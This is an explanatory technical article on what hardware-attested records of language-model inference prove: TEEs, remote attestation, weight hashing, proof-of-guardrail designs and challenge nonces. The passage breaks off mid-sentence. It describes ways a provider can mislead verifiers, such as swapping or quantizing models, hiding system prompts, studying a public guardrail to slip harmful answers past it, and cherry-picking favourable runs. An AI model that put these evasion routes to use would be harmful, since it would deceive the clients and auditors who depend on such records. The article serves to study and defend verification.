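# What hardware-attested records of language model inference prove to an outside verifier

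## What is a hardware-attested record of inference?

Inference means running a trained model on a prompt to produce text. Most people who use a large language model send their prompts to a company through an application programming interface (API), and the company's servers send back an answer. A hardware-attested record of inference is evidence about one such run. It contains the prompt, the answer, and a statement about the program that produced the answer from the prompt. The server's processor signs that statement with a key that the server's owner is not supposed to be able to extract. The company that runs the model and presents the record is the prover, and anyone outside the company who checks the record, such as a client, an auditor or a regulator, is the verifier.

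Without such a record, the verifier has little evidence of what the provider ran. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that a client picks a model by name, pays for it and receives only text. The provider may have served a different model from the one it advertised and billed for, which *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) calls model substitution. It may also have compressed the model to save money, or sent some of the requests to a cheaper one. According to *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026), users and outside auditors typically cannot control how the provider samples the text or see its internal logs.

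Statistical tests can help a little. One such test, *API-TAIL*, sends 200 requests to an API and scores the returned text on the auditor's own machine. When a provider swapped the model on 10% of requests, the test detected it with a probability of at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings, and it raised false alarms on honest providers at most 6.9% of the time. The test evaluates a provider's traffic as a whole, so it cannot establish where a particular answer came from.

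Kind (2025), in *What Does Verifiable Inference Get You?*, sets out what a client would want to know about a single answer. Kind writes a run as O = M_P(I), where I is the input, M the model, P the parameters it runs with and O the output. A provider can interfere with any of the four, so a full assurance has four parts:

1. Input integrity: the model received the input that the client sent.
2. Parameter integrity: the model ran with the parameters that the client sent.
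3. Model integrity: the model that ran is the one the client requested.
4. Output integrity: the client received the output that the model generated.

By Kind's account, Anthropic has silently modified the inputs to its models, and OpenAI regularly swaps models without telling users.

### Tokens, temperature and seeds

The parameters need their own guarantee because of how a language model produces text. The model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses the text so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to them and adds it to the text. The process then repeats, so an answer of 500 tokens takes 500 draws.

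Temperature is a number that controls how adventurous the draws are. If token i has score z_i and the temperature is T, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over all tokens. Take three candidates with scores 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1 their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At temperature 0.5 the favourite rises to 87%, and at temperature 2 it falls to 51%. By convention, temperature 0 means always taking the token with the highest score. Another common parameter, top-p, limits the draw to the likeliest tokens, just enough of them for their probabilities to add up to p.

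Computers usually make random draws with an algorithm that turns one starting number, the sampling seed, into a long sequence of random-looking numbers. The same seed always gives the same sequence. Suppose the first number is 0.70. At temperature 1, the favourite covers 0 to 0.67, so 0.70 selects the runner-up. At temperature 0.5, the favourite covers 0 to 0.87, so the same seed selects the favourite. In principle, the prompt, model, parameters and seed together determine the answer. But one prompt has many possible answers, all of them genuine, and a provider who chooses the seed can influence which one appears.

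### Hashes and signatures

A record of inference relies on two tools from cryptography. The first, a hash function, turns data of any length into a short fixed-length value. SHA-256, a common hash function, gives 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same data always give the same hash, but changing even one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different texts with the same SHA-256 hash, so someone who hands over the hash of a document today cannot swap the document tomorrow without the recipient noticing. A hash used this way is called a commitment.

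A digital signature uses a pair of linked keys. The holder of the private key computes a signature from a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature was made from that message with that private key. The check does not reveal whose key it is, so the verifier also needs a certificate, which is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given chip or company. Another certificate covers the key that signed the first, and so on up a chain, until the verifier reaches a root key that it has to accept for some other reason, such as AMD publishing the key as its own.

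### Remote attestation, step by step

A hardware-attested record of inference relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that isolates a program from the machine's owner. According to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, even the operating system's kernel cannot read the memory of a program in a TEE, debugging tools do not work there, and the hardware can produce a signed document about the code inside. Intel's older SGX technology protects selected parts of an application. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect an entire virtual machine, a software-defined computer with its own operating system, which makes it easier to move an existing service into the TEE.

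Isolation alone proves nothing to an outsider. In the talk *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*, Bursell, the head of an industry consortium, gives the example of asking someone he does not trust to run his program in a TEE. When that person says it is done, Bursell has only their word for it, which is what he was trying to avoid relying on. Remote attestation replaces their word with a signed attestation report.

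*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure in terms of a prover who wants to convince a verifier that a public program f, given an input x and possibly a secret s, produced the output r = f(x, s).

**Loading.** As the program loads, the hardware computes a hash of it, called the measurement m. For a virtual machine, the measurement covers the firmware, the kernel and the other software that starts the machine, so a change to any of them changes m. To check m, the verifier needs to know the expected value. If the source code is public, the verifier can build the program and compute that value; otherwise the verifier has to rely on whoever supplies it. Phala's *Attestation report*, the documentation of a commercial service, advises clients to get their list of acceptable hashes independently rather than trust the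 source code link included in the record.

**Running.** The program takes x and produces r. The hardware signs nothing at this point, and the verifier relies on the isolation to keep the owner from interfering. A model's weights, the billions of numbers learned in training, may load after the hardware measures the program. In that case, the measured program has to hash the weights itself, because otherwise m does not identify which model ran.

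Next the program commits to the prompt x and the answer r by computing d = Hash(x, r) and asking the hardware for a report that contains d. Reports have a small free field for this purpose, which holds 64 bytes on both AMD's and Intel's chips. *SEV-SNP Platform Attestation Using VirTEE/SEV* (Dewey and Gonzalez Villalobos, 2023) suggests a public key or a unique message as possible contents for AMD's field. A prompt and an answer will not normally fit into 64 bytes, but a hash of them will, and the full texts are sent alongside the report.

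**Signing.** On AMD's chips, a built-in security processor signs the report, including m and d. *EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes the two stages Intel TDX uses. The virtual machine gets an unsigned report from a module on the host, then passes it to a separate protected program, the Quoting Enclave, which signs it. The second stage is necessary because only the same machine can check the unsigned report.

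To check a report, the verifier follows its certificates up to the manufacturer's root. In AMD's chain, the root key signs an intermediate key, which signs a key specific to the chip and its firmware version, which signs the report. Dewey and Gonzalez Villalobos also have the verifier compare the firmware versions and the chip's identity in the certificate with those in the report. The verifier then compares m with the expected measurement, hashes x and r, and compares the result with d. On Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, Jin and colleagues needed about 98 milliseconds to make a report and 5 to check one.

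The verifier still has to trust people throughout. RFC Editor's *RFC 9334*, a reference document on remote attestation architecture, puts the manufacturer at the root of trust. The verifier stores the manufacturer's key and accepts its assurance that the chips measure and sign correctly. If the factory let signing keys leak, or an attacker extracted one from a finished chip, anyone holding the key could forge reports. In *Mind the Trust Gap*, which describes a prototype of a private chat service, Biderman, Narayan and Ré say they trust NVIDIA and AMD but not the cloud company or the people who run the data centre. They acknowledge that their demonstration did not fully meet these assumptions. It ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, inside virtual machines with closed-source code, so its users also had to trust Azure. With Nitro Enclaves, the cloud company is part of the root of trust by design,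 since Amazon's own system does the measuring and protects the keys.

### Combining the CPU's report with the GPU's

Large models do most of their arithmetic on graphics processors (GPUs), but a GPU does not make a complete TEE by itself. The program that receives the prompt, splits it into tokens and launches the calculations runs on the central processor (CPU), and it needs protection too. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) describes the usual set-up, which combines a TEE on the CPU, a GPU in confidential mode, and encrypted traffic between them.

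The protection varies by GPU generation. *Confidential LLM Inference* reports that NVIDIA's H100 does not encrypt its main memory or the direct links between GPUs, though Biderman and colleagues describe all data on the H100 as encrypted. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips also encrypt the direct links between GPUs, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

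A GPU makes its report in much the same way as a CPU. Schambach and colleagues describe the process for NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Software inside the protected virtual machine sends the GPU a random value. The GPU returns a report containing that value and signs it with a key that it generated while starting up. A second key, which NVIDIA built into the device, signs the first. The checker confirms that NVIDIA has not revoked any of the certificates, then downloads NVIDIA's list of correct measurements for that driver and firmware and compares them one by one with those in the report. A match shows that the GPU is genuine, is in confidential mode and has known firmware. The GPU's report does not cover the model or the prompt, so the verifier needs the program on the CPU to identify them.

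That makes it important to join the two reports properly. In *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs*, Patidar, Bindra and colleagues (2026) describe software that collects the NVIDIA GPU's report and some data about the machine, and places them in the free field of the Intel CPU's report, though this 64-byte field can hold only a hash of them. Intel's signature then covers both reports, so nobody can later replace the GPU's report with one from a different machine.

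Intel (2026) describes another arrangement for its own checking service, Intel Trust Authority. The client's software collects evidence separately from the CPU and up to eight GPUs. Intel checks the CPU's evidence and forwards the GPUs' evidence to NVIDIA, which returns a signed verdict. Intel then includes that verdict in its own signed token. A verifier who accepts this token without looking at the original reports trusts both companies as chip makers and as checkers of the evidence. NEAR AI, which sells inference inside TEEs, says its use of Intel's service separates the party that runs the workload from the party that verifies it. Intel is separate from the operator, and customers can still get the raw evidence. But Intel also made the CPU, so a flaw in its keys or hardware would undermine both the CPU's evidence and Intel's check of it.

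### Confidentiality and integrity

Most commercial services of this kind sell privacy. NEAR AI calls its product Private Chat, and its main promise is that nobody outside the TEE, including the company, can read a user's messages. This is confidentiality, but a record of inference needs integrity, which shows what ran. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of the field, treats confidentiality and integrity as separate goals and lists freshness, the assurance that evidence is not old, as another.

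The same hardware can serve both purposes, but a service built for one may not deliver the other. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the user's ability to verify the workload as optional in a system that protects user data. Without it, the data may still be confidential, but the user has to take the model owner's word for that. In Biderman and colleagues' protocol, attestation happens once, at the start of a chat, and an encrypted channel carries everything afterwards. This may well satisfy the person in the chat, but an auditor who reads the transcript later needs a signature that ties the answer to the prompt and to the attested program.

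Jin and colleagues, by contrast, want users to be able to check what ran, but do not try to hide the prompt or the answer from the developer. Signed records can also exist without a TEE. *AEX* (2026) proposes attaching a signed statement to each API response that links it to the request. A trusted issuer signs the statement, and the verifier has to believe that issuer about what happened on the server.

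Services that tie answers to hardware often avoid making a new report for every response. Instead, the program creates a signing key pair inside the TEE, puts the public key in the report's free field, and signs each answer with the private key. The *Verification Guide* of io.net, which rents out GPUs, describes this method. A client checks the report once, then checks the ordinary signature on each answer, which is quick. The guarantee holds only if the private key never leaves the TEE.

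A report can also include a challenge nonce, an unpredictable value that the verifier chooses and sends to the prover. If the report contains this value and has a valid signature, the verifier knows that the hardware signed it after the challenge was sent, so it can't be an old report presented as new. This kind of attestation is interactive. In non-interactive attestation, the prover makes the record without a live challenge from the party who later checks it.

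### A sample record

In the record below, the first five fields are invented. The hardware fields take their names and values from a sample token that Intel published in June 2026, except for the contents of `tdx_report_data`. The program commits to the first five fields with a hash in this free field, as in the scheme of Jin and colleagues.

| Field | Sample content | What the verifier does with it |
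|---|---|---|
| `nonce` | 32 random bytes | Compares it with the challenge it sent |
| `model` | Hash of the weights | Compares it with the hash the developer published |
| `prompt` | "Does clause 4 allow early termination?", plus any system prompt | Compares it with what the client sent |
| `settings` | Temperature 0.7, top-p 1, seed 1234 | Compares them with the settings requested |
| `output` | "No." | Compares it with the answer received |
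| `tdx_report_data` | Hash of the five fields above | Recomputes the hash |
| `tdx_mrtd` | 91eb2b44… | Compares this hash of the virtual machine at launch with the expected value |
| `tdx_rtmr0` to `tdx_rtmr3` | 59dc57e1…, 70c3be9f…, 3142d247…, zeros | Compares these hashes of later-loading software with the expected values |
| `tdx_td_attributes_debug` | false | Confirms that debugging is off |
| `attester_tcb_status` | OutOfDate | Decides whether to accept outdated firmware |
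| `hwmodel`, `measres` | GB100, success | Confirms the type of GPU and NVIDIA's verdict on it |
| `eat_nonce` | dfd20f0d… | Confirms that the GPU answered the current request |
| `iat`, `exp` | 20:42:17 and 20:47:17 UTC, 16 June 2026 | Checks when Intel issued the token and when it expires |
| Signature | Intel Trust Authority's | Follows the certificates to Intel's root |

The `OutOfDate` entry means that the hardware is genuine but lacks current security updates, and Intel's sample lists six security advisories alongside it. Even with a valid signature, the verifier needs a policy for whether to accept such a machine. The two times apply to the token, and neither shows when the model ran. The last `tdx_rtmr` register is empty in Intel's sample, but Phala has its clients use it to check the application's configuration.

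The most important field is `tdx_report_data`, which the hardware copies into the report without interpreting it. The hash stops anyone from altering the first five fields afterwards, but a badly written program could still commit to false values. So the verifier also has to read the code behind the measurements to check that it provides Kind's four guarantees. The code must feed the model the same prompt that it hashes, pass the listed temperature and seed to the sampler, hash the weights it loads, and commit to the text the model generated.

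## What does a valid record establish, and what does it leave open?

A valid record establishes which program the TEE loaded and what text that program received and produced. The record's value depends on what the program contains, because an AI service has many parts and the measurement may cover only some of them. The record designed by Jin and colleagues is a useful case because they built it for a narrow purpose, tested it and described its limits.

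AI agents are language models that can use software tools and act on someone's behalf. Developers run them as bots on platforms like Telegram. A developer may claim that a guardrail, a program that blocks unsafe or false content, checks everything the bot writes. Users can't verify this, and the developer could skip the guardrail or run a weakened copy. Publishing the whole agent would let users verify the claim, but it would also reveal the agent's system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, which may be a trade secret.

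The proof-of-guardrail system splits the service into a public program f, which contains the guardrail g, and a private agent A. All messages to and from A, and all of its tool requests, pass through f. A loads only after the hardware has measured f, so users can check f without seeing A.

### From the signature to the guardrail

Suppose a user sends a message x and receives an answer r with a record. The user can reason as follows:

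1. The measurement m has the expected value, so the TEE loaded exactly f.
2. The code of f commits to Hash(x, r), and the hash matches the user's texts, so x went into f and r came out.
3. The signature leads back to Amazon, so a TEE produced the report and the developer did not forge or edit it.
4. The code of f runs g before it releases any answer, so g ran before the user received r.

The link between x and r comes from the code, not the hardware. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026), a work in progress at the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, proposes a standard format for records of inference. It warns that hashes of a request and a response do not prove that the model produced that response from that request. A malicious program in a genuine TEE could sign a well-formed record of a run that never happened. Even a program that isn't malicious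 may hash the request as it arrived and then alter it before passing it to the model.

Jin and colleagues tried three kinds of tampering. Changing one line of the guardrail's code made the measurement fail to match in all 10 attempts. Changing a random byte of the report made the signature check fail in all 100 attempts, and changing the answer after f had released it made the hash fail to match in all 100. These results follow from the cryptography, so the tests mainly show that the implementation works. None of the tests involved an agent that attacks f from inside the TEE.

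The guardrails and the agent ran 25% to 38% slower in the TEE than outside it. In one test, the agent took an average of 2.8 seconds to write a response instead of 2.1. The machine used for the TEE cost $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for an ordinary machine that could run the same agent. Most of the price difference arises because a Nitro Enclave has to keep the guardrail, its supporting software and a Linux kernel in memory, which requires a larger machine.

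Their Telegram demonstration also shows that what a record proves depends on what the program hashes. In that version, the program hashes the answer but not the question. In the example they print, a user asks whether to put $20,000 of savings into a new crypto token, and the agent's answer starts with "No." The record would be equally consistent with any other question. The answer in the chat also differs from the one in the report. The chat message continues "You should not put the entire $20,000", while the report continues "Do not put the whole". The two can differ because the agent submits its intended answer to obtain the report and then writes to the user. A user who hashed the chat message would find that it did not match the record.

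### Genuine records of bad answers

A guardrail can run exactly as published and still make the wrong decision. Jin and colleagues measured how often this happened with two public guardrails. The first was Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. On unsafe content its precision was 0.59, meaning that 59% of the messages it flagged really were unsafe. Its recall was 0.54, so it caught 54% of the unsafe messages and missed the other 46%. A common way to combine the two numbers is the F1 score:

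F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This gives 0.56, where 1 would be perfect. Loki, a program that checks factual claims by searching the web, did better, with an F1 score of 0.76. It identified 81% of the false answers but labelled only 61% of the true answers as true.

The record is still useful because it identifies the exact guardrail, so the user can look up its error rates. But those rates are measured on ordinary messages, and a malicious developer can send other kinds. Because the guardrail must be public for users to compute m, the developer can also study it and find harmful answers that it lets through. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its users while presenting a valid proof for every message. They recommend that users insist on guardrails that researchers have tested heavily, and warn developers not to advertise the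 system as proof of safety.

The same gap exists when the program in the TEE is the model itself. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) considers a funding body that uses a language model to score research proposals, and points out that attestation can show that the approved model applied the approved scoring criteria. If the criteria favour a certain style of proposal, attestation shows that the model applied flawed criteria consistently. If the training data was biased against some institutions, the model carries that bias into every attested run. An applicant who suspects unfair treatment would learn from the record that the approved model scored their proposal, but they would need to test the model on many proposals to find out whether it treats applicants fairly.

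### The agent and its hidden instructions

In proof-of-guardrail, the agent A loads after the measurement m is taken, so m is the same whatever agent runs. The developer could replace the agent between two questions and both records would still be valid. Jin and colleagues accept this because they only set out to prove that the guardrail ran.

A more serious problem arises if A can interfere with f. The agents in Jin and colleagues' experiments can run tools, and they share a TEE with the guardrail. If a flaw in f let A execute arbitrary commands there, A could bypass the guardrail while m still matched. Jin and colleagues suggest that f should accept only text from the developer, such as a system prompt, and no executable code. That would make A much less dangerous to f, but the verifier would still have to trust that f has no other flaws.

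Text alone can greatly change an agent's answers. A shopping agent with a system prompt that includes an instruction to favour one brand would give biased advice, but the guardrail would not flag the advice as unsafe, and every record would be genuine. A verifier who read the code of f would not see this instruction, because the system prompt is part of A.

Other designs differ in how they treat the system prompt. *AEX*, which attaches signed statements to API responses, lists the absence of hidden prompts, hidden document retrieval and hidden policy systems among the things it does not prove. Tsyrulnikov uses a single hash for the whole request and mentions separate hashes for the system prompt, retrieved documents and tool results only as ideas for a future version. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) goes further, with a record that links the output to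 the model, the user's inputs and a fixed system prompt.

If the system prompt is public, a verifier can hash it and compare the result with the hash in the record. If it is secret, the verifier can still compare records, since two records with the same hash come from runs with the same prompt. The verifier can then tell that the developer did not give one customer a different prompt, but can't tell what the prompt is.

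### Binding the weights to the measurement

A model's weights usually load after the measurement too, so the measurement doesn't cover them. One remedy is to build the weights into the measured virtual machine image. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells inference inside TEEs, chose not to do this so that it could use one image for many models. Another remedy is to have the measured program hash the weights as it loads them. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes an open-source server that does this for a secret model and puts the hash in the attestation evidence. A verifier can trust the hash after checking the server's code. In the same design, an auditor's program runs the model on a benchmark inside another TEE, so the verifier can also use the hash to match the secret model to its score.

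A hash in a record is much weaker evidence if the verifier has not checked the code that put it there. Tsyrulnikov's format requires a field for the model's hash, but Tsyrulnikov cautions that this field alone does not prove that the server loaded or ran those weights.

Tinfoil's own method, Modelwrap, adds a check to every read from disk. It has four steps:

1. Modelwrap downloads a specific version of a model from Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models, and packs the files into a read-only disk image.
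2. It divides the image into blocks of 4 KB and computes a 32-byte hash of each block. Then it hashes these hashes in groups of 128, hashes the results in groups of 128, and continues until one root hash remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree.
3. Tinfoil puts the root hash in the kernel command line, a list of settings that the operating system receives as it starts. The hardware's measurement covers this list.
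4. When the inference server reads a block, a part of the Linux kernel called dm-verity hashes the block and follows the tree up to the root. If even one bit is wrong, the read fails and the server never receives the block.

The measurement therefore covers weights that have not loaded yet. The tree lets dm-verity check one block without hashing the rest, because only four rounds of grouping separate any block from the root, even in a 140 GB model with about 34 million blocks. The tree also takes up little space, since a 32-byte hash is about 0.8% of a 4 KB block.

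Tinfoil took 13 minutes and 25 seconds to prepare the 554 GB model Kimi K2. Loading a model from a fast disk takes about 80% longer with dm-verity's checks. Once the weights are in the GPU's memory, dm-verity no longer checks them and the model runs at full speed. From then on, their protection depends on the isolation of the TEE and the GPU.

Checking every read also guards against an attack that an ordinary signature on the model files would miss. The machine's owner could alter the disk after the server had downloaded the files and verified their signature. With Modelwrap, the altered blocks would fail their check when the server tried to load them.

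Tinfoil presents this partly as an answer to customers who worry that a provider is silently serving a quantized model, one whose weights are stored with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 saves three quarters of the memory but can make the answers worse. Anyone can download the public version of an open model, run Modelwrap on it and compare the root hash with the one in the attestation. If the provider's disk held a quantized copy, the two hashes would differ.

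However, software can also quantize a model after reading it. Tsyrulnikov notes that a model hash identifies only the stored files. Quantization and other run-time optimisations can make the running model differ numerically from those files. To rule this out, the verifier has to know how the inference server was configured as well as what it read from disk. Tinfoil's measurements also help establish the configuration. According to its documentation, the boot process compares the configuration file with a hash in the kernel command line before it checks the weights and starts the service. Tinfoil also uses unmodified public inference software, which is easier for an outsider to examine than a private version. The evidence that the model was not quantized therefore comes from the root hash, the server's code and its settings together.

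For a private model, the root hash proves less. Customers can see that the hash stays the same from day to day, so they know the provider has not swapped the weights. But they can't compute it themselves, and they have only the provider's description of the model.

### What Cohere's documentation claims

Cohere, which develops language models, offers attestation for its Model Vault Encrypted service. According to Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, the evidence shows whether the hardware is genuine, whether its configuration is secure, and whether it is running the expected code. That code includes the firmware, the kernel, the inference software, the rules for which containers (packaged programs) may run, and the GPU's firmware and driver. Cohere writes this code and acknowledges that whatever runs in the TEE can see the customer's text. It publishes the source and makes the builds reproducible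 so that a customer can rebuild the software and compare the measurements.

These are strong claims about the software, but the list does not include the weights. Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* explains that dm-verity protects the root filesystem, the main disk image of the operating system, and that on AMD machines the root hash is in the measured kernel command line. Tinfoil uses the same mechanism for weights. If Cohere's weights are inside that image, the measurement covers them. If they load from elsewhere, a customer would need a separate commitment to know which model is running.

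Cohere also says that every response includes a certificate with proof of the policy, the CPU, the GPU and the software. Its description of the certificate includes no hash of the prompt or the answer. Such a certificate describes the environment that served the response. To use it as a record of inference, an auditor would also need something that ties it to the text, such as the Hash(x, r) of Jin and colleagues. Cohere states that the verification status displayed in its app is informational and does not prove which environment served a particular request.

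### Models behind an attested program

In some services the model runs outside the attested program. The agents that Jin and colleagues tested used GPT-5.1, which f called through an external API. The public code of f shows how it makes the call, and the developer can add checks that the response came from the genuine API. The record therefore attests to the call but does not show which model produced the text, and Jin and colleagues leave the verifier to decide whether to trust the API.

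This also affects their guardrail, which used Llama Guard 3 through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to various model providers. So m identifies the code that requests and acts on Llama Guard's verdict, but the model itself runs elsewhere. If a provider replaced Llama Guard with a weaker model, the record would look the same. Running the guardrail's model inside the TEE would close this gap, but a model of that size would probably need more than the single general-purpose machine they used.

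A similar problem occurs with gateways, which are servers that receive requests and forward them to the machines where models run. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) proposes running gateways in TEEs. In its description, a remote party learns from an attestation that a specific image is running in a genuine TEE. A gateway's image contains the forwarding software but no model.

In principle, a client who has verified a gateway can also learn something about the next machine, if the gateway's measured code checks that machine's attestation and forwards the request only when the check passes. In *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, Bednar wrote software for connecting to Venice, a private inference company whose service partly works this way, and audited what its attestations cover. The client's software encrypts the prompt to a key in an Intel TDX attestation. A gateway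 operated by Phala decrypts the prompt and sends it to an attested router, which sends it to a machine with a GPU.

Bednar verified the attestations as far as the router. After that the evidence ran out, because the software serving the model and the model's weights were both outside the measured claims. The gateway had weaknesses of its own:

- It checked the router's attestation, but on the route that Venice used it did not enforce the result. If the check failed, the gateway recorded the failure and forwarded the prompt anyway.
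- It compiled its code while starting up and used stored files that the hardware had not measured. A summary that Bednar posted as Juraj (2026) calls this an "attested recipe, not attested binary".
- Its start-up script could install a key giving someone full remote access to the machine, and the attestation did not reveal whether it had.

The same summary leaves the weights off its list of problems. Juraj reasons that a swapped model gives worse answers but does not leak the user's text, so it affects correctness and not confidentiality. That is a sensible way to judge a private chat service, but correctness is the main point of a record of inference. Tinfoil and the service that Bednar audited can both truthfully say that they use attested hardware, but only Tinfoil's clients have a measured value, a root hash, that they can compare with a published model.

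Other providers have this issue too. *Is private inference real yet?*, a public registry, tests the attestations of several providers every day. In its May 2026 results, seven models passed the checks for genuine CPU and GPU hardware but failed the check for an attested backend, the server behind the gateway. Four of the seven belonged to NEAR AI. Its gateway checked that each backend was a genuine, up-to-date Intel TDX machine, but it had no list of approved software, so any such machine would pass regardless of the software it ran. According to the registry, one client program closes this gap by keeping its own list of expected measurements.

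That client also compares the name of the model in use with the name the user requested. On 5 May 2026, this check caught a request for DeepSeek-V3.1 that had gone to a Qwen model. Comparing names is enough when a service reports the switch honestly or switches by accident. To catch a provider that gives a false name, the client would need a measured hash of the weights.

Verification software has begun to check a provider's hardware and its model weights separately. *Teep* (2026), an open-source program that checks providers before sending them a prompt, has up to 29 checks for the server that runs the model. One is for proof of the specific weights, and others test whether the hardware is genuine. A user can therefore see when a provider has passed every hardware check but has not shown which model it runs.

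A valid record can cover only part of the machine that produced it. The first version of Tsyrulnikov's proposed format covers only the CPU's attestation. A provider may issue these records from a machine with a confidential GPU, but must not present them as evidence that the GPU was in confidential mode.

### Recording what reaches the program while it runs

Even if the measurement covers every part of the service, it describes the program only at launch. The machine's owner still controls the program's later inputs, including network messages, files and replies from the operating system. If the program has a bug, a malicious input can overwrite part of its memory and change how it behaves, but the measurement stays the same because the hardware has already taken it.

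Huang, Kao and colleagues, in *EXIA*, a paper from the NDSS security conference in 2026, propose recording these inputs. They treat the program as a machine that starts in a state s_0 and moves to a new state with each input. Ordinary attestation verifies s_0. Their system also keeps a running hash of the inputs e_1, e_2 and so on:

EIM_i = H(EIM_(i−1), e_i)

EIM stands for external-input measurement, and H is a hash function. Each value depends on the one before, so the final value changes if anyone alters, adds, removes or reorders an input. Suppose a user sends two prompts and the machine's owner inserts another input between them. The user computes the final value from two inputs and the system computes it from three, so the values differ and the user knows not to trust the answer.

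In proof-of-guardrail, f itself hashes the message it receives, so a compromised f could commit to false data. *EXIA* instead uses a separate component, with more privileges than the program, to hash each input before the program can read it. A malicious input may still take over the program, but the program cannot remove that input from the hash.

Huang and colleagues prove that if s_0 and the final hash both match the values the user expects, the program ends in a trustworthy state. The proof assumes that the user's own inputs do not trigger the bugs and that the hardware and the recording component work correctly. A legitimate prompt could still crash the program, but they treat that as a reliability problem, not a security one.

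The main restriction is that the verifier must know every input. The only user of a program can meet this requirement, as can someone verifying a training run on a public dataset. It is harder to meet for a commercial language model service, where one server may handle prompts from many people at the same time. Each customer would need to see all the others' prompts to compute the expected hash, and a later auditor would also need the full set of inputs.

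The published tests used small models. Huang and colleagues tested inference on two image classifiers, LeNet-5 and AlexNet. Recording added between 1.15% and 18.3% to LeNet-5's running time and between 0.53% and 2.58% to AlexNet's, with smaller increases for larger batches of images. The only language model they used was a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. They tested its training, which took 0.47% longer with recording, but not its inference.

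Prompts are short, so recording them should take little time. But the weights also count as inputs if the program reads them from outside the TEE. On AMD hardware, the prototype took 1.51 milliseconds to hash each 4 KB of input. At that speed, hashing a 140 GB model would take about 14 hours. Huang and colleagues suggest several ways to speed this up, including parallel hashing and special processor instructions.

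## How can a prover cherry-pick genuine runs, and what does a challenge nonce prevent?

An attested record describes only one run of a service, even when the measurement covers every part of that service. Suppose a letting company uses a model to answer tenants' questions about their leases, and a tenant asks whether clause 4 allows early termination. The model answers "Yes" in 95% of runs and "No" in the other 5%. The company prefers "No", so it cherry-picks by running the model privately until that answer appears and presenting the record of that run. The record passes every check because the approved program ran in a genuine TEE, the hashes match and the certificates lead back to the manufacturer.

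The other runs stay hidden because the hardware signs each report separately, and a report contains nothing about other runs. If the company deletes 49 records and keeps one, the remaining record doesn't change.

### The arithmetic of repeated runs

If a favourable answer appears with probability p in each run, then n independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one run produces it is

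1 − (1 − p)^n

If the letting company runs the model 50 times, the chance of getting an answer that appears in 5% of runs at least once is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. The table also shows the chances for an answer that appears in only 1% of runs.

| Private runs | Chance of getting a 5% answer | Chance of getting a 1% answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 50 | 92% | 39% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |
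| 500 | Almost 100% | 99% |

Extra runs take little time. Jin and colleagues measured 2.8 seconds per response in a TEE, so generating 50 responses one after another would take about 2 minutes and 20 seconds.

Cherry-picking also makes the record much weaker evidence about the model. Suppose the verifier doesn't know whether the model says "No" in 5% of runs or in 95%. If the company ran it only once, a "No" is 19 times as likely at the 95% rate as at the 5% rate, which is strong evidence for the higher rate. If the company could pick from 50 runs, it would find at least one "No" 92% of the time at the 5% rate and practically always at the 95% rate. The ratio falls from 19 to about 1.08, so the verifier learns almost nothing about which rate is correct.

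Asking more questions doesn't prevent cherry-picking, because the company can choose which run to show for each question. Suppose each run has a 5% chance of producing a favourable answer. If the company runs each of ten questions once, the chance that all ten answers are favourable is about one in ten trillion. If it runs each question 50 times in private, the chance that it gets at least one favourable record for every question is about 45%.

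*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), which addresses a different security problem, assumes that the server cannot choose the sampling randomness and that any retries are limited and auditable. An attested record alone does not establish either condition.

A verifier can try to limit the company's choice of runs by sending a challenge nonce, but the effect depends on how the program uses it. Copying the nonce into the report shows that the record is fresh, and hashing it together with the request ties the record to that request, but the company can still choose among 50 runs. The program can remove that choice by deriving the sampling seed from the nonce.

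### Showing that a record is fresh

RFC 9334 notes that many TEEs have no clock of their own and cannot rely on an outside one, so they cannot use a timestamp to prove a record's age. With a nonce, the verifier can rely on its own clock, because the hardware must have signed the report after the verifier sent the nonce. This requires an extra exchange of messages, and the verifier has to remember each nonce until the reply arrives.

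A nonce shows that the report was signed after the nonce was issued, but the answer in the report may be older. RFC 9334 warns that the values in a report may be much older than the signature, and gives the example of a device that saves values when it starts up and signs them once it has a network connection and a nonce. A badly designed inference program could likewise generate an answer on Monday and sign it together with a nonce that arrived on Friday. The verifier therefore needs to check that the measured code reads the nonce before it runs the model.

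Alternatively, the verifier can trust the program to record how long it waited between producing a value and making the report. Suppose the report arrives 8 seconds after the verifier sent the nonce, and the program recorded a wait of 3 seconds. The value is then at most 11 seconds old, and the verifier can compare this with the longest delay it will accept.

Researchers can prove that a protocol rejects old evidence. Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-TLS*, did so for a protocol that attests ordinary applications which call protected programs in Intel's SGX, not language models. They described the protocol to Tamarin, software that checks whether any possible sequence of events would break a stated property. The simulated attacker could read, block, change and resend messages, but could not break the cryptography. Tamarin confirmed two properties that concern replay:

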